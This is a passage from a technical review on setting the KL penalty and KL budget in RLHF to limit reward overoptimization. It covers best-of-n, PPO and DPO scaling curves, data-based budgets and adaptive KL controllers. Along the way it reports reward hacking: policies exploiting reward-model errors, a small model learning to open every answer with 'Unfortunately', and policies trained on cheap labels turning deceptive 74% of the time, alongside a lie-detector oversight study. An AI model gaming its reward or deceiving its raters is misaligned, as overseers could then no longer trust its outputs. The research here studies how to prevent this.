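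- For any θ₁ < θ₂, the ratio p_θ₂(u)/p_θ₁(u) strictly increases with u.
- The derivative ψ(u, θ) = ∂ ln p_θ(u)/∂θ is continuous and strictly increasing in u.
- The true reward is bounded and non-negative.

Four patterns are then possible: a steady rise, a steady fall, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. The tilted policy meets the first two conditions, with θ = 1/β and the proxy score in place of u.

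However, these conditions don't guarantee a single turning point. The earlier example with true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1 satisfies all three but has more than one. The proof relies on a theorem by Samuel Karlin that limits how often an average can change sign. That theorem applies to the average of a fixed function, but the proof applies it to the true reward times ψ, which changes with θ.

Applying the theorem to the true reward minus a constant c gives a correct version. As θ increases, the expected true reward crosses c no more times than the true reward does as u increases. So if the true reward rises and then falls as u increases, its expected value has at most one peak.

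To find the peak, HedgeTune needs M responses with both a proxy and a true score. It estimates the slope of the expected true reward as

R(θ) = (1/M) · Σ T(uᵢ) · ψ(uᵢ, θ) · p_θ(uᵢ),

and finds the θ at which R(θ) = 0, for instance by bisection. For best-of-n, ψ is 1/n + ln u, and the algorithm treats n as continuous and rounds it at the end.

In one of Khalaf and colleagues' illustrations, the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is the response's proxy-reward percentile as a fraction, so it peaks at the 92nd percentile. The expected true reward under best-of-n is then proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which peaks at n = √156, or about 12.5. On a scale where the best response is worth 1, the average true reward is 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, and 0.32 at n = 80.

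The true scores need to be collected only once, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language-model judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute for routine use. In their first experiment, they generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post with a Pythia model and made the proxy misleading only among the highest-scoring summaries. HedgeTune found the peaks in true score for best-of-n. When the top 5% of summaries had misleading scores, tuned soft best-of-n scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

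The second experiment used trained proxies. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the AlpacaFarm reward model provided the gold scores. The researchers trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, with either no label noise or 25% of labels flipped, and repeated each run with four seeds. They applied the proxies to 800 of the prompts. When the gold reward rose and then fell, a tuned setting reached the peak. When a proxy conflicted with the gold reward from the start, the reference policy was the best choice. The experiment used about ten million gold-scored responses, far more than people could rate.

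A setting that works for some prompts may not work for others. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods on simulated robots, which chose among 75 candidate actions using an inaccurate simulator. The best soft-selection settings raised the rate of safe task completion from 48.7% to 53.0% under one kind of simulator error and from 44.5% to 45.8% under another, but no single setting was best for every error. The paper also used accurate scores from three tasks to set the relative weights of safety and progress, then tested those weights on 57 other tasks. Safe completion rose slightly under one kind of error and fell under another.

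### Adapting HedgeTune to β

To use HedgeTune for β, a developer would keep the original proxy scores instead of percentiles, because the KL penalty acts on the scores. The developer weights each response from π₀ by exp(r/β) and looks for the β at which the weighted covariance of true and proxy reward, averaged over prompts, is zero. This requires no training runs, but the sample may contain none of the responses that matter at small β. Training may also fail to reach the tilted policy.

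People could instead rate responses that have already been selected. Khalaf and colleagues also introduce best-of-Poisson, which is best-of-n with n set to 1 plus a Poisson-distributed number with mean μ. Its output is within 0.007 nats of a policy tilted by percentile with the same average percentile. A developer could have people rate its outputs at several strengths and use the KL divergence of the highest-rated strength as a budget for training. This needs about 150 samples per response at 4 nats and about 60,000 at 10 nats, so it is practical only for small KL budgets.

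Another option is to test the zero-covariance condition on a trained policy's own outputs. For two independent responses to the same prompt,

Cov(T, r) = ½ · E[(T₁ − T₂)(r₁ − r₂)].

If people rate such pairs, a positive average of this product means β should go down, and a negative average means it should go up. A single trained policy is enough to find the direction, although the result is exact only for the tilted policy. Ratings are better than simple choices here because choices hide the size of large differences, so rare but terrible responses would count too little. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a quality gap of 5 moves the choice probability from 50% to 99%, which is only 40% of the increase it would give if the probability rose in proportion to the gap.

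### What a sweep costs in human labels

The most direct method is to train a policy at each β and have people compare its responses with the reference policy's. Suppose one setting wins 60% of these comparisons and another wins slightly more. The table shows how many comparisons are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| Difference in win rate | Comparisons per setting | Total for nine settings |
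|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 350 | 3,200 |
| 5 points | 1,500 | 13,000 |
| 2 points | 9,300 | 84,000 |

For comparison, the basic helpfulness dataset in Bai and colleagues' controlled test had about 44,000 comparisons. A sweep needs about 30% of that number of labels to detect 5-point differences, and nearly twice that number to detect 2-point differences.

Testing two trained policies against each other takes fewer comparisons than testing each against the reference policy. If they beat the reference 60% and 65% of the time, then under the Bradley–Terry formula the better one should beat the other about 55% of the time. Detecting this difference takes about 700 comparisons, while detecting the difference between their win rates against the reference takes about 2,900. If the true reward has a single peak as the penalty varies, a developer can also search by comparing neighboring settings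 and discarding the loser and every setting beyond it. For nine settings, this takes at most four tests, or about 2,800 comparisons. Near the peak, neighboring policies may be too similar to tell apart, but choosing the worse one then does little harm.

A language-model judge can further reduce the number of human labels needed. The judge scores all the responses, people label a random subset, and the average difference between the judge's scores and the human labels on that subset corrects the judge's bias. With enough judge scores and the best weighting, a correlation of 0.6 between the judge's scores and the human labels reduces the number of labels needed by 36%.

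Choosing among nine settings gives far less opportunity to exploit a judge than training a policy against it, but it still favors lucky results. If all nine settings were equally good and each had 1,500 comparisons, the highest measured win rate would be about 1.9 percentage points too high on average. An unbiased estimate of the chosen policy's quality therefore requires a new set of labels.

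## What measured overoptimization curves say about the KL budget

A sweep needs thousands of human labels partly because it uses no assumption about how the true reward changes with KL divergence. If the true reward always followed a curve of the same shape, with only two unknown coefficients, a few measurements would be enough to locate the peak. In 2022, Gao and colleagues looked for that shape in an experiment that most later measurements of overoptimization build on.

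### The gold-model experiment

Human labels were too expensive for the hundreds of measurements the researchers needed, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held out 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold rewards as optimization progressed. They shifted and rescaled the gold scores so that the reference policy's average score was 0 and the scores had a variance of 1.

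This design measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. Gao and colleagues say its main limitation is that it leaves out the further gap between labels and what people really want. They add that the results might not carry over to human judges, for instance because reward models resemble one another.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty in nearly all runs. The other was best-of-n selection by proxy score, which involves no training and has a KL divergence that follows from n alone. If no two responses have the same score, the percentile u of the selected response has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 under the reference policy. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which works out to

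K = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Except when n is small, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples.

### Two fitted curves

Writing d for √K, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gain in gold reward well:

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·ln d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. The square root is a natural choice because the true reward is proportional to √K when the true reward and the error are independent and Gaussian. In that case b would be zero and the best-of-n curve would be a straight line in d. A positive b bends the curve down, so the gold reward eventually falls. b decreased smoothly enough with proxy size to predict the peak gold reward from that size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of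 a fit proxies of all sizes.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for policies very close to the reference policy. The researchers tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which fixes the slope but extrapolated much worse. They also tried replacing it with a power of d, which needs a third coefficient.

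Both curves are averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can differ greatly from the average, so a KL budget that is right on average will be wrong for many prompts. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses, by proxy score, was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, the highest of the listed answers.

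### From coefficients to a budget

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·ln d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). Squaring the value of d at the peak gives the KL budget. The coefficients in the table are invented for illustration.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
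| Best KL budget | a²/(4b²) | exp(2a/b − 2) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| Illustrative coefficients | a = 0.6, b = 0.1 | a = 0.6, b = 0.2 |
| Best KL budget with these | 9 nats | 55 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 36 nats | 403 nats |

The budget for reinforcement learning depends exponentially on a/b, so small errors in the coefficients change it a lot. If b is 10% larger, the best-of-n budget falls from 9 to 7.4 nats, but the reinforcement learning budget falls from 55 to 32 nats.

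The reward changes slowly near the peak. If d is x times its best value, the remaining share of the peak gain is 2x − x² for best-of-n and x·(1 − ln x) for reinforcement learning, whatever the coefficients.

| KL budget used | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the best | 75% | 85% |
| Half the best | 91% | 95% |
| Twice the best | 83% | 92% |
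| Four times the best | 0% | 61% |

If these formulas hold, a developer who uses reinforcement learning only needs to estimate the best KL budget to within a factor of two. Stopping short of the peak also does less harm than overshooting it by the same factor, so it is better to err on the low side.

Two measurements of the true reward determine a and b. With the illustrative coefficients for reinforcement learning, the gain is 0.92 at 4 nats and 1.29 at 16 nats. If judges overestimate the gain at 16 nats by 0.05, the fitted budget is 86 nats instead of 55, but training to 86 nats loses only about 3% of the peak gain. Both measurements come from well before the peak, though, so the calculation assumes the formula holds in a range where nobody has checked it for the model being trained.

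It might be possible to make some of the measurements on a smaller policy. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started from a higher gold score.

Gao and colleagues predict that fresh labels extend the KL budget. They consider k rounds of training, each with a new reward model trained on fresh labels, and assume that the coefficients stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up. Splitting a fixed total distance d into k rounds then raises the final gold reward by b·d·ln k, because each round stays on the steep early part of its own curve. They did not test this, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

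### A penalty that acts like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several KL coefficients. A larger coefficient made the KL divergence level off sooner, but at any given KL divergence the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. They concluded that the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early.

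At the same KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had a higher proxy reward than those trained without it, but no more gold reward, so all of the extra proxy reward was error. A developer who compared the runs by proxy reward would wrongly conclude that the penalty had helped.

If this result holds generally, tuning β is mostly unnecessary. A developer could train once with β = 0, save the policy at regular intervals, and have a judge pick the best version. The developer would still have to find the KL budget, but that would take one training run instead of one for each β. A penalty would still be convenient for keeping a run near a chosen divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly concludes from the experiment that using some KL regularization matters, but which form probably does not. In inverse problems, the number of Landweber iteration steps can likewise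 replace α.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be "particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". They also point out that PPO itself limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which indirectly slows its drift from the reference policy. Setting β to zero in PPO therefore does not remove every restraint. They do not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

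Later experiments contradict the equivalence. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels and judged the results. They tuned the penalty for each model size and used the win rate during training to stop runs early, both with and without the penalty. The table gives win rates against reference responses.

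| Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

If the penalty acted only as early stopping, the last two columns would be about equal. The difference may come from the training algorithm. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of GRPO with a single update per batch of responses, so PPO's limit on each update has no effect. They also found that penalizing the size of the policy's gradient, without any KL penalty, gave higher win rates than the KL penalty at all three sizes. So two policies can differ in quality for reasons that the KL budget does not capture.

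So a developer shouldn't assume that β is irrelevant. A developer can easily check this with two runs, one with a penalty and one without. If a judge rates their outputs equally at the same KL divergence, early stopping is enough. If the judge rates the penalized run higher, β needs tuning too.

### Curves for direct alignment algorithms

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, show that DPO is subject to overoptimization even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO (a squared loss) and SLiC (a hinge loss), each with seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those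 in the dataset, and took the models' win rate as a proxy for the true reward.

With all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Many runs with a small β did best after training on only a quarter of the data, and got worse as the divergence kept growing. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference policy than the larger models did, and it began to overoptimize almost immediately. With IPO, the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no overoptimization. A β tuned on a small model may therefore give a very different KL divergence on a large one.

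*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports a similar pattern when a gold reward model scores the outputs. The performance of existing methods peaked after 30–40% of the data. The paper's method adds a penalty whose effect resembles early stopping, and its performance kept rising or stayed level at a much lower KL divergence.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the formula d·(a − b·ln d) to their win rates, with a typical error half that of a quadratic in K. A quadratic in d, the shape that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the logarithmic formula. The choice between these two hardly matters when the measurements extend past the peak, because both curves then peak in about the same place. If the measurements stop before the peak, the two formulas can give very different budgets. For the measurements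 at 4 and 16 nats in the example above, the quadratic in d puts the peak at about 19 nats, and the logarithmic formula puts it at 55.

The decline also has a different cause than in ordinary RLHF. Because the set of comparisons is finite, the policy can raise the probability of responses that nobody compared. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. A policy that splits its output evenly between these two minimizes the DPO loss, but so does one that almost always produces the third response, which was never compared. In line with this, they found little or no relationship between how well a DPO model fitted the preferences and how good its summaries were, so the training loss can't be used to tell when the KL budget is used up.

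### A budget from the number of comparisons

All these curves require measuring the true reward. A rule based on the size of the preference dataset would be much more convenient, since developers always know that size. Gao and colleagues found that more data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but they found no clean formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. A dataset contains M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of their rewards. The policy sees the prompt and the results of the comparisons and picks a suitable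 response. The reference policy picks without any information about rewards. For every policy with an average KL divergence of at most K from the reference policy,

average gain in true reward ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The two limits have separate proofs. The limit from K follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which was used earlier to bound the reward error. It implies that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2K).

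M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Since the rewards are independent, the comparisons contain no information about any other response, so picking one of the others gains nothing on average. At most about 2pM of the compared responses are suitable for the prompt. Even given their exact rewards, a policy could only pick the best of them, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ·√(2·ln N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of picking a response outside the dataset.

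Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to the bound. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked of about e^K suitable responses. When K and the dataset are large, this gains about

σ·√(2·min(K, ln(p·√(2M)))).

Since ln √M is half of ln M, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound. Noisy labels don't change the result for large datasets, because each response appears in many comparisons and the noise averages out in its share of wins.

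They advise letting K grow in proportion to ln(pM). They argue that a slower increase would waste some of the data and a faster one would risk overoptimization. The table shows the budgets for K equal to ln(pM). The last column converts each budget to a coefficient with the formula for a Gaussian proxy reward, K = σ²/(2β²), which gives β = σ/√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy.

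| Comparisons M | K if p = 1 | K if p = 0.01 | Limit on the gain, p = 1 | β, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6.4 nats | 1.8 nats | 3.6σ | 0.28σ |
| 3,000 | 8.0 nats | 3.4 nats | 4.0σ | 0.25σ |
| 30,000 | 10.3 nats | 5.7 nats | 4.5σ | 0.22σ |
| 300,000 | 12.6 nats | 8.0 nats | 5.0σ | 0.20σ |

Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds only 4.6 nats to the budget and lowers β by a fifth. If the rule is right, a developer with a good β for one dataset would hardly need to change it for a larger one, as long as the proxy reward keeps the same spread.

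The absolute level of the budget is much less certain. It depends on p, which measures how informative comparisons for one prompt are about another, and nobody knows p for a real dataset. A hundredfold error in p shifts the budget as much as a hundredfold change in the amount of data. Even if p is known, the theory leaves K uncertain by a factor of two, because the bound stops growing at about ln M and the construction at about half that.

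A more basic problem is that overoptimization does not occur in the construction behind the rule. The proxy there is the average true reward given the comparisons, so its expected value under any policy equals the expected true reward, and optimizing it harder can never lower the true reward on average. In this construction, a KL divergence above ln(pM) brings no benefit but does no harm. Real reward models overrate some responses, and M alone does not determine how much harm that does.

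Treating the rewards as independent is also unrealistic, because a real reward model learns features such as relevance or politeness that help it score responses nobody has compared. These features can make a dataset far more useful than the count of 2M responses suggests. They can also cause similar scoring errors across many responses.

### Testing the data-based rule

Aouad and colleagues tested their formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 responses to each, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. The datasets ranged from 600 comparisons, which cover two prompts, to all 300,000. For evaluation, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts, applied best-of-n at many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy.

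If the theory is right, this peak should rise linearly with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a linear fit in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Replacing best-of-n with the tilted policy, approximated by reweighting the sampled responses, gave nearly the same results. The gold rewards were visibly non-Gaussian for the four prompts whose distributions were plotted, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on the Gaussian assumption.

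These results are good evidence that returns diminish quickly as data accumulate, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A straight line in ln M explained almost as much of the variation (99.0%), because √(ln M) is nearly linear in ln M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Statistical tests favored the square root for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but not for the smallest.

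When noise changed about a third of the labels, the fits were looser, at around 95–96%, and ln M fitted slightly better than √(ln M) for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues suggest that with noisy labels, more comparisons are needed before the predicted pattern appears. This case is closer to practice because real preference labels are also noisy.

The formula may also fail for small datasets. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training for four epochs on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, while using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially. This supports counting distinct comparisons, but it also suggests that performance improves only above a threshold, whereas the formula predicts a smooth rise.

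None of these experiments tests the advice about K directly, because they measure the height of the peak and the advice concerns its location. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, the height of the peak is a·√K/2, where K is the best budget. The theory predicts that the peak rises by about 25% between 3,000 and 300,000 comparisons. That rise could come from a best budget 57% larger with the same a, as the rule implies, or from an a 25% larger with the same best budget. To distinguish these, the researchers would have to compare K at each peak with ln M.

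Aouad and colleagues drew too few samples to reach the budgets recommended for the larger datasets. With 8,192 responses per prompt, best-of-n reaches only 8 nats, the recommended budget for 3,000 comparisons when p = 1. Reaching 12.6 nats would take about 800,000 responses per prompt. Best-of-n and reweighting both use samples from the reference policy, so the experiments involved no policy training. They leave policy training and tests with human preferences to future work.

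### Why best-of-n budgets do not carry over to reinforcement learning

Even a well-tested KL budget for best-of-n would be a poor guide for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, best-of-n ended at 8.4 nats, with 12,500 responses per prompt, while PPO runs went up to about 150 nats. A developer who stopped PPO at 8 nats because best-of-n peaked there might give up most of the possible improvement.

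The penalized objective does not cause this. Best-of-n comes close to the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence, and *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* proves that it approaches the optimum under idealized conditions. With normally distributed scores, the best of 1,000 responses averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, at a divergence of 5.9 nats. The tilted policy with the same divergence averages 3.44.

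Trained policies do worse than best-of-n at the same KL divergence because training also changes things unrelated to the reward. Suppose improving a policy's answers adds 6 nats of divergence, and changing its phrasing in ways that affect neither the learned reward nor the true one adds 44. If the two changes are independent, the total is 50 nats, but the policy is no better than one at 6 nats. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while the divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. They conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare how much different methods optimize.

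The same problem affects the conversion to β. With a Gaussian proxy reward, a coefficient of 0.25σ gives the exact tilted policy a KL divergence of 8 nats, but training with that coefficient may end at a quite different divergence.

The usual formula for best-of-n also overstates the divergence when responses repeat. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it as one. If a prompt has just two equally likely responses, the true divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 8 nats for n = 8,192. A budget calculated from the formula may be too high for prompts with few sensible answers.

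Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward than against KL divergence. A developer could therefore use best-of-n to find the proxy reward at which judged quality peaks, then stop reinforcement learning near that value. The match is only approximate, because reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward for the same gold reward, and later reached a higher peak.

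## Adjusting the coefficient during training

Training with a fixed β can end at a KL divergence that the developer did not intend. A developer with a KL budget can instead adjust β during the run, raising it when the divergence is above the budget and lowering it when the divergence is below. The run then ends near the budget, but the developer still needs another way to choose that budget.

### Steering toward a KL target

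Ziegler and colleagues brought this method to language models in 2019. Their controller repeats four steps throughout training:

1. Measure the policy's current KL divergence from π₀.
2. Compute the relative error, (KL − target) / target.
3. Clip the error to between −0.2 and 0.2, and call the result e.
4. Multiply β by 1 + 0.1·e.

The table shows three updates with a target of 10 nats and a starting β of 0.1. The measurements are invented, and a real policy would move more slowly.

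| Measured KL | Relative error | After clipping | New β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 nats | +0.50 | +0.20 | 0.1020 |
| 11 nats | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.1030 |
| 9.5 nats | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.1025 |

Clipping prevents one noisy measurement from changing β by more than 2%. It also makes the controller slow, since doubling β takes at least 35 updates. The writing-style runs had about 1,950 batches, so β had time to reach almost any value.

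Ziegler and colleagues called this a "log-space proportional controller". Each update starts from the previous β, so ln β is roughly its starting value plus 0.1 times the sum of all past clipped errors. A persistent error therefore keeps moving β in the same direction until the KL divergence reaches the target.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used KL targets of 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description, in continuations of 24 tokens. Lambert traces the idea of adjusting the penalty to reach a target KL to the original PPO paper, which included a variant that doubled the penalty coefficient when the KL was well above the target and halved it when the KL was well below.

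Software libraries usually write the rule with a "horizon". In OpenDILab's *kl controller*, the multiplier is 1 + e·n/H, where n is a number of steps and H is the horizon. The ratio n/H replaces the 0.1 in step 4, so a longer horizon makes β change more slowly.

Morozov's discrepancy principle also adjusts a coefficient until a measured quantity reaches a target. Its target is the noise level in the data, but a KL target reflects the reward model's error only if the developer uses information about that error to set it.

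### PID control

Engineers often use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller for this kind of task, for example to hold an oven at a set temperature. It adds up three terms. The proportional term responds to the current error, the integral term to the accumulated past error, and the derivative term to how fast the measurement is changing. Applied to the KL penalty, the standard form is

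β = K_P · (KL − target) + K_I · (sum of past errors) + K_D · (recent rise in KL per step).

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used gains of K_P = 5, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 50, with a KL target of 0.15. Suppose the divergence is 0.17, past errors add up to 3, and the divergence has recently risen by 0.0004 per step. The proportional, integral and derivative terms are then 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, which add up to a β of 0.15. If the divergence jumped to 0.27, the proportional term alone would rise to 0.60 in one step, while Ziegler and colleagues' controller could raise β by only 2% in that step.

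β can jump around if it responds quickly to a noisy measurement. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore average the derivative over roughly the last 100 steps and count it only when it is positive. They apply the cutoff after averaging because random rises and falls mostly cancel in an average. If they discarded the falls first, the average would be positive even when the divergence was steady. They also keep β at 0.05 or above so that the penalty doesn't vanish whenever the divergence dips below the target.

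### The target is still a choice

The 2026 study tests a way to reduce deception in preference training. A lie detector uses a model's internal activations to flag suspicious responses. A simulated labeler that is reliable but expensive judges the flagged responses, and a simulated cheap labeler that tends to prefer lies to the truth judges the rest. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and then train a policy against the reward model. They do this with Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of 0.6 billion to 32 billion.

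A fixed β would have allowed different divergences at different sizes and confounded the comparison. The controller avoided this by keeping the divergence close to 0.15 throughout. Hollinsworth and colleagues picked that number to overlap with the divergences in an earlier study and to avoid reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward. This was reasonable for their purpose, but they did not derive it by calculating the best budget.

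The coefficients needed to hold this target varied considerably, even for a single Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Only the detector's sensitivity, and so the labels, differed between these runs:

| Share of lies the detector was set to catch | Median β | Highest β |
|---|---|---|
| 58.5% | 0.13 | 7.76 |
| 69.5% | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 79.8% | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 90.3% | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 98.3% | 0.09 | 0.25 |

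In the first run, β ranged from its floor of 0.05 to 7.76. The median β in the third run was more than twice that in the last, so no single fixed value would have given the same divergence in all five runs.

Policies with the same divergence differed in quality. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, an 8-billion-parameter policy gave deceptive answers 74% of the time, compared with 47% for its reference policy. Better labels produced much more honest policies at the same target. The target also did not prevent every shortcut, as the smallest Qwen model learned to begin nearly all its answers with "Unfortunately".

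The four-response example, in which the proxy badly overrates the rare response D, has the same problem. A controller with a target of 0.60 nats would reach it at β = 1, where the policy is slightly worse than the reference policy. With a target of 2.87 nats, it would reach the target at β = 0.5, where the true reward is −1.55.

Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, also uses a PID controller with a target of 0.15 to train an agent that works with images and videos. Zhou defines the target as an average per token, so a 100-token output would have a target of 15 nats. When the agent keeps learning during use, the penalty is based on its divergence from a moving average of its recent policies, which should stay between 0.10 and 0.20 per token. Without the safety controls, the divergence rose above 0.4 and accuracy collapsed.

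### The coefficient as a Lagrange multiplier

Constrained optimization gives a second way to solve for β. Capping the divergence at K nats is the Ivanov form of the problem, and β is then the Lagrange multiplier of the cap, which is the price per nat that makes an optimal policy use exactly its budget. For a single prompt, the right β minimizes the dual function

g(β) = β·ln Z + β·K,

where Z is the normalizing constant of the tilted policy. The slope of g is K minus the tilted policy's divergence. Gradient descent on g therefore raises β when the divergence is above the cap and lowers it when the divergence is below. This is very close to what the controllers do. The curvature of g is Var(r)/β³, which is never negative, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum.

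For a cap of 0.60 nats in the four-response example, g is 2.18 at β = 0.5, 1.78 at β = 1 and 2.12 at β = 2. The minimum is near β = 1, and its value of 1.78 is the highest proxy reward attainable under the cap. A developer could estimate both g and the reward–KL curve from samples of π₀ before any training.

Other methods constrain a reward. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024) considers rewards that combine several simpler reward models, each measuring one aspect of quality. The weights among them are hard to set, and pushing any model's score too high can cause overoptimization. The method uses Lagrange multipliers as weights that change during training, which keeps each reward model within the range where it is a useful proxy. A gradient-free search finds those ranges during a single run, so the developer doesn't need to do separate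 runs first. The search still needs some measure of quality besides the reward models' scores.

Moskovitz and colleagues passed each multiplier through a tanh function to keep it between −1 and 1. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports that this left multipliers high for too long after the policy had met its constraint. Tanh is nearly flat at large values, so lowering its input from 3 to 2 reduces the multiplier only from 0.995 to 0.964. The paper replaced tanh with clipping.

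*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) solves for the multiplier through a dual function of the same kind. In one experiment, the policy chose between two responses to each prompt. It was trained to maximize a learned safety score while keeping the average helpfulness score at −0.647 or above. The reference policy's helpfulness was −0.887. The trained policy reached −0.648 on the training prompts and −0.629 on held-out prompts, and its safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. The researchers still had to set the helpfulness threshold and the KL coefficient, which was 0.3.

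Training a large policy is harder because the policy and the multiplier change at the same time. If the multiplier responds to an outdated policy, the two can oscillate around the solution instead of converging. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* studies an update designed to make the final policy converge. Here too, the developer must specify the thresholds.

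### The return to fixed coefficients

According to Lambert, most developers have gone back to a small fixed β or no penalty at all. Hugging Face's TRL library included an adaptive controller up to version 0.11.4. The next version replaced the library's original PPO trainer and dropped the controller, so the removal may have had little to do with how well the controller worked. Another library, open-instruct, applies a fixed β of 0.05 directly in the loss. Adaptive control is still available elsewhere, such as in PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*.

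The change in rewards is probably more important. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* describes how automatic checks often replaced learned reward models for mathematics, code and tool use. The recipes without a penalty come mostly from this kind of work, and they include those for GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and the 2025 Olmo models as further examples with rule-based rewards, but they also cite a 2025 Kimi recipe that kept the penalty for stability.

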